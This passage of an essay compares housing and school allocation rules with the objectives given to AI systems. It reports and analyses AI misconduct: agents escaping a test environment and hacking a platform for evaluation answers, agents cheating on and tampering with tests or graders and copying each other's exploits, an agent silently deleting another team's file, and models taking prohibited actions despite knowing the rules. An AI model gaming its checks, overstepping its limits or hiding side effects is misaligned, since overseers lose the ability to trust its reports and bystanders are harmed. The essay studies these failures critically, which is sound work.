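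The calculations can also help with the difficulty Lindblom described. Johnston and colleagues gave policymakers two concrete policies with estimated results, so nobody had to start by defining fairness in the abstract. Narayanan wants officials to work out their goals while they build and test a model, and wants the public to be able to see the choices. He thinks democratic politics should settle how much inequality is acceptable. A council could publish several versions of a rule, showing how many people each would help and which groups would lose, and vote on them before the software is used.

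## What carries over to objectives for AI systems

A council that cannot agree on weights might instead ask a language model who should come first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on records of homeless households in St. Louis.

### A language model as caseworker

The researchers gave two language models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, the answers of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people to the city's vulnerability surveys between 2021 and 2024. Language models rank long lists unreliably, so the researchers showed them two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing, a long-term placement with support, and which should get emergency shelter. The researchers drew about 40% of the possible pairs at random and combined the models' choices into a ranking. A household ranks higher if it wins many comparisons, especially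 against others that also win many. The researchers ran the procedure twice with each model.

The table gives rank correlations. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, unrelated rankings 0, and exactly reversed rankings −1.

| | Llama's two runs | DeepSeek's two runs | Models' rankings and VI-SPDAT scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.12 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
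| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

A model that disagreed with the VI-SPDAT might have been right, since Los Angeles found serious faults in the VI-SPDAT, but two nearly unrelated rankings of the same families cannot both be right. The random choice of pairs may explain some of the disagreement, although each family took part in about 280 comparisons per run. The models also relied on different survey answers each time, and questions left blank were among the strongest influences in several rankings.

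On a simpler task, the models behaved much like members of the public. The researchers took ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment with 458 online participants and showed each pair ten times to eight models, including GPT-4. A model that saw only facts about the households usually repeated its answer to the same pair but, like the participants, favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the less vulnerable one in others. When the models saw only the predicted risks of returning to homelessness, each became highly consistent, and all but GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the household with the lower risk.

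US homelessness policy calls for the opposite, putting the most vulnerable people first. So if a county handed over its ranking without stating a goal, the ranking would still follow one, but perhaps not the one the county's funders intended.

The full rankings came from small models released in 2023 and 2024, because the researchers would not send confidential records to an outside company and needed models they could run themselves. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, repeated the exercise with models of similar size and looked more closely at the contradictions. Suppose a model puts family A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No ranking can respect all three answers. The researchers summarise such contradictions with a coefficient of consistency,

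*ζ = 1 − T ÷ Tₘₐₓ*

where *T* is the number of circular triples and *Tₘₐₓ* the largest number possible. A judge who never contradicts itself scores 1. One that tosses a coin for every pair makes a quarter of all triples circular and scores close to 0.

Of the three models, Llama's judgements contradicted one another least within a run and Qwen's most, yet Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next. An agency that checked only whether it got the same list twice could therefore miss that the list rested on contradictory judgements. The share of triples of households with contradictory judgements stayed about the same as the researchers added households. If the contradictions had come only from close calls, that share should have fallen, because most triples in a larger group would contain households with very different needs. The steady share suggests that the models' judgements were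 also contradictory for households whose needs were far apart.

Tests of stronger models have used constructed cases instead. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) has 14 models rate requests for money one at a time, rank them, and divide $10,000 among the claimants, to see whether the three answers agree. But consistency alone would not be enough. In one experiment in *Fair Like Us?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost perfectly uniform answers. It favoured proportional shares, as people did, but almost never favoured the maximin share, another standard of fairness, which people usually accepted. A better model may remove the randomness in St. Louis but leave open whose idea of need it applies.

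### Proxies under search

Allocation proxies often missed the people they were meant to find, because a hardship such as having no access to a doctor also kept their need out of the records.

Developers also train AI systems on measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. These stand-ins also fail where they matter most, but for a different reason. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including behavior that scores well only because of mistakes in the scoring.

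Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 attempts at a programming task, and ten of them pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests. If the task is fairly easy, another 100 attempts might pass by solving it, so one in eleven of the passing programs exploits the flaw. If the task is very hard and only one attempt solves it, ten in eleven do. If the task is impossible, all of them do. Passing the tests is therefore the least reliable sign of a correct program on the hardest tasks, where the user most needs help.

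*Specification gaming* means that an AI system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not want. In one case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

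Parents in Boston gamed the school assignment rule by misreporting their preferences, while the rule kept assigning seats as the district had written it. In specification gaming, the AI system that is supposed to carry out the objective exploits the gap between what was written and what was intended. Strategy-proofness solves Boston's problem because it removes the incentive to misreport preferences, but it doesn't prevent an agent from rewriting a test it is supposed to pass, since that involves no reported preferences.

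Strategy-proofness also works because parents can only submit a list, and the district handles everything else. A coding agent, by contrast, may be able to edit the files that grade it. The nearest counterpart in the allocation cases is the Los Angeles case manager who wanted clients to get homes and also filled in the form that decided who got them. Even that case manager could only distort who got the existing homes. An allocation rule can only hand out places, while the agents in July found an option that nobody had offered them.

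One could reply that this is an ordinary defect and that developers are already removing it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, provides good evidence for that view. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios and counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. Some of the results, including those InternetUA gives for Claude and Grok, are as follows:

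| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%, so training on imperfect measures does not inevitably produce frequent cheating. The lesson from allocation should therefore be weaker than "every proxy will be gamed". But an average over 25 scenarios may not predict what a model will do elsewhere, since small changes to its surroundings can greatly change its behavior.

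### One sentence in the instructions

Boston's reserve for neighbourhood children achieved almost nothing because of the order in which the district filled its seats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that a single sentence had a comparable effect on AI agents.

Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Working alone, 7% of agents running one OpenAI model cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy.

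The team instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence accurately described the procedure, and the rule against cheating was still there, but many agents acted as if they had been given permission to cheat.

Agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Once the record included a cheat that the tests had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. Adding one line to note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying of the same cheat from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. The cheat they saw was nearly always labelled as rejected. The rejected code may have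 shown them a method that worked.

Warnings from honest teammates had a larger effect. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective when they came after the cheat had been accepted in the record, with 82% of agents still cheating.

Such details arguably don't deserve much worry. Someone can find a bad sentence by deleting it and running the test again, whereas a disagreement about goals can last for decades. Dur and colleagues found Boston's problem similarly, by rerunning old assignments in a different order. Cheating also did not always persist when a fresh agent took over. Agents given only written notes from a predecessor that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% for those whose predecessor had seen an empty record.

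But Boston had one order of filling seats, while agents get new instructions in every deployment. A fix that works for one model may also not work for the next. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for one OpenAI model but only from 95% to 81% for another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so even the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

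A threshold can contain a value judgement too, as Allegheny's weight of one half for homelessness did. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) shows how to find one that nobody wrote down. It asks a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and, separately, whether to send the patient to hospital. Suppose missing an emergency costs *M*, an unnecessary visit costs *U*, and the probability of an emergency is *p*. Sending the patient in is better when

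*pM > (1 − p)U*

A model that starts sending patients in when the probability of an emergency reaches 10% treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as a wasted visit. If it starts at 25%, the ratio is three. A hospital could work this out from the model's answers alone, even if the seller keeps the product's workings secret, and then decide whether it agrees with the ratio.

Developers who write down their values in full still have to turn them into something they can measure. OpenAI checks whether its models follow its Model Spec, which describes how they should behave, by having another model grade their responses. Staff test the grading criteria on sample responses that people have labelled as compliant or not, and investigate disagreements. The car-loan team that Passi and Barocas studied did nothing this careful, but OpenAI's method still relies on a chain of proxies, from a value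 to a document, to a set of criteria, to a grader's verdict.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Better wording can close particular gaps, but nobody can foresee all of them. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to an employment contract. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that such contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot anticipate every situation or describe everything they care about.

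Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around it. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but law, custom and other people's expectations supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should study how these outside institutions complete human contracts, and build AI systems that can draw on something similar.

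The allocation cases support the first half of this argument. Sweden's Education Act did not settle whether Lund could turn a child away because others lived nearer the school, so a court had to decide. Los Angeles's survey barely counted terminal cancer, so a charity's staff appealed to the authority directly. In both places, someone had to deal with a case the rule had not settled, and neither gap was a sign of careless drafting.

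The cases are less encouraging about the institutions. Gothenburg had a school department, auditors and three levels of court, and hundreds of children still stayed at schools the city had chosen using the wrong distances. Institutions also take months to act. Anthropic has observed that present ones are built on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough, and AI agents may act too fast for that.

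An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how little time there can be to catch a flaw in a grader. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that 100 agents working together on 71 open problems correctly solved 37 of them in just under an hour. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through the agents' shared library, and the group used it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved.

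Some of the agents tried to uphold the missing terms. tbreak reports that about 24% acted as whistleblowers, for example by auditing false proofs, warning others and filing complaints. They could not stop the exploit because the designers had given them no means of enforcement. Gothenburg's headteachers and software developers had the same difficulty when they warned the department about straight-line distances before the placements went out.

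Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield seem right that an objective needs institutions around it, but for fast systems those institutions have to be in place before the work starts. In the DeepMind experiment, a grader that stopped accepting work after a credible complaint would have helped, but an inquiry the following spring would not have.

### Principles instead of rules

If a capable model understands what people mean, its designers can also deal with gaps in its objective by giving it principles and letting it work out the rest. For example, a current language model hardly needs to be told that a vase should stay upright.

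OpenAI moved in this direction on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The spec now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about avoiding two opposite mistakes. A model that obeys only the literal words is of little use in situations its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. The quoted solution is for the model to point out what a person may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to them.

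Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should act and why, relies more on character than OpenAI's approach, which Mowshowitz describes as based on principles and rules of action. The two differ only in degree, since OpenAI has retired much of its detailed guidance but kept its firmest prohibitions unchanged.

Some experimental evidence supports teaching reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results in separate audits.

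In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was setting out priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found in their experiments that one kind of training generalised badly. But it means that assuming success on a few tests will extend to everything a model does is risky.

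A model can also understand a rule and still break it. Vaid's agents had the rule against cheating in their instructions, so those that cheated were not filling a gap in the instructions. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own evaluations, without prompting any model to cheat. According to The Decoder, every frontier model the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but took them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. More capable models may therefore greatly reduce the problem of incomplete instructions without solving specification gaming.

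Housing and school authorities have mostly moved the other way, from judgement to rules. Elster thought scandals such as Seattle's "social worth" committee prompted the change. It is also easier to hold an authority to a rule. Two Gothenburg families won in 2024 because the city had used a priority that was not on its published list. Their case would have been much harder if the city had published only a promise to act with care.

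Examples can make principles more definite, provided they cover the difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and do not show what the model should do when values really conflict. A housing authority that illustrated "greatest need" only by comparing a dying man on the street with a healthy man in a flat would have the same problem.

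The allocation cases therefore support using rules where someone may need to prove a breach or where a mistake would be very damaging, and principles for situations nobody has anticipated. OpenAI's current mix of firm limits and broad values is at least consistent with this.

### Whose values

Even if a model understood its principles perfectly and always followed them, people would still disagree about what the principles should be. The models that favoured the lower-risk household in St. Louis were applying one defensible idea of who should get help, but the law required another. Their choice did not result from a misunderstanding.

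Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, could help developers who train models on people's judgements. These developers already have to decide whose judgements to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. Training will combine the judgements in some way even if developers do not deliberately choose a method.

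Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers to a contested question in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the usual training method in effect scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. If every pair is compared equally often, B scores highest, because it wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%.

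| | Share of comparisons won, truthful raters | Share won if the 60% claim to prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 70% | 40% |
| Answer C | 20% | 50% |

If raters are truthful, the model learns to give answer B. B wins because the comparison includes C and everyone prefers B to C, so A would win if an engineer dropped C. The 60% of raters who prefer A can get the same result by falsely ranking C above B, just as Boston's parents moved a school down their list.

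This is ordinary gaming by people, and a strategy-proof rule mostly cannot prevent it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a vote has three or more possible winners, the only strategy-proof rules are those that let one voter decide everything. Deferred acceptance avoids this result because each family cares only about its own child's seat. When everyone has to live with the same answer from the same model, there are no separate outcomes to assign. Strategy-proofness, the best-known achievement of school choice design, therefore does not carry over even to the part of AI design that most resembles school choice.

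In one respect, AI developers have an easier task than a school district, because a model can be blunt with one user and gentle with another, whereas two families cannot both have the last seat at a school. Much disagreement about how a model should behave needs no vote, since each user can choose the behavior they prefer. Collective decisions are necessary only where one person's use affects someone else, or where the developer must set a limit for everybody.

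### Who may appeal

Voting on values in advance also has the weakness Lindblom identified, since people often discover what they care about only when they see a particular decision. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue that designers cannot remove the vagueness in a term like "safe" by technical means alone. When designers choose what to measure and optimise, they also settle disputes about values. People affected by a system should therefore be able to dissent throughout its development and use, so that designers can learn where those choices went wrong.

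The allocation cases are good evidence that complaints reveal what designers missed. A lawsuit produced the data showing how New York's local preference worked in different kinds of district. Clients in Los Angeles knew that people would hide an addiction from a stranger at a busy desk, and their advice went into the new survey.

These cases also show the drawbacks of letting people contest an objective. Objections often conflict, as they did in Amsterdam, where the public split about evenly over the new points. People with time and confidence object more. Amsterdam's parents went to court to demand swaps of school places, which would have made listing schools honestly a worse strategy for later families, and the judge was probably right to refuse. A right to contest an objective should therefore give people an answer from someone who has the power to correct a mistake, without letting them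 change the objective on request.

AI systems have few such arrangements for people who are not their users. OpenAI ranks the authority of instructions by whether they come from the company, a developer building on its models, or a user. Bystanders give no instructions, so they must rely on the rules about harm for protection.

In one example from Gray Swan's test, according to Faisal, a user asked an agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams shared. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The team that lost the file had given no instruction and might not have known whom to ask.

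Mowshowitz reports that since OpenAI's October update, users can override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. He was sorry to see this, but notes that it may make little practical difference because users could already do much the same. The change seems more questionable when the side effects fall on someone else, because the user can then waive a protection meant for that person.

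A bystander who did complain would face the same problem with the burden of proof that defeated Kronblad in Gothenburg, because the developer and the user hold the instructions and the logs. Publishing the Model Spec helps, since it lets people compare a model's behaviour with what OpenAI said it wanted, but they can do so only if they know what the model did and what it had been told to do.

An appeal also needs reasons that somebody can examine. School districts can usually name the child with higher priority, and even a lottery leaves a number to check. Pokharel and colleagues point out that when a model's comparisons contradict each other, a person's place depends on how the software happens to resolve the contradictions. Suppose St. Louis used such a ranking and the family in 300th place asked why it was not higher. An official could run the model again and might find the family in 150th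 or 500th place.
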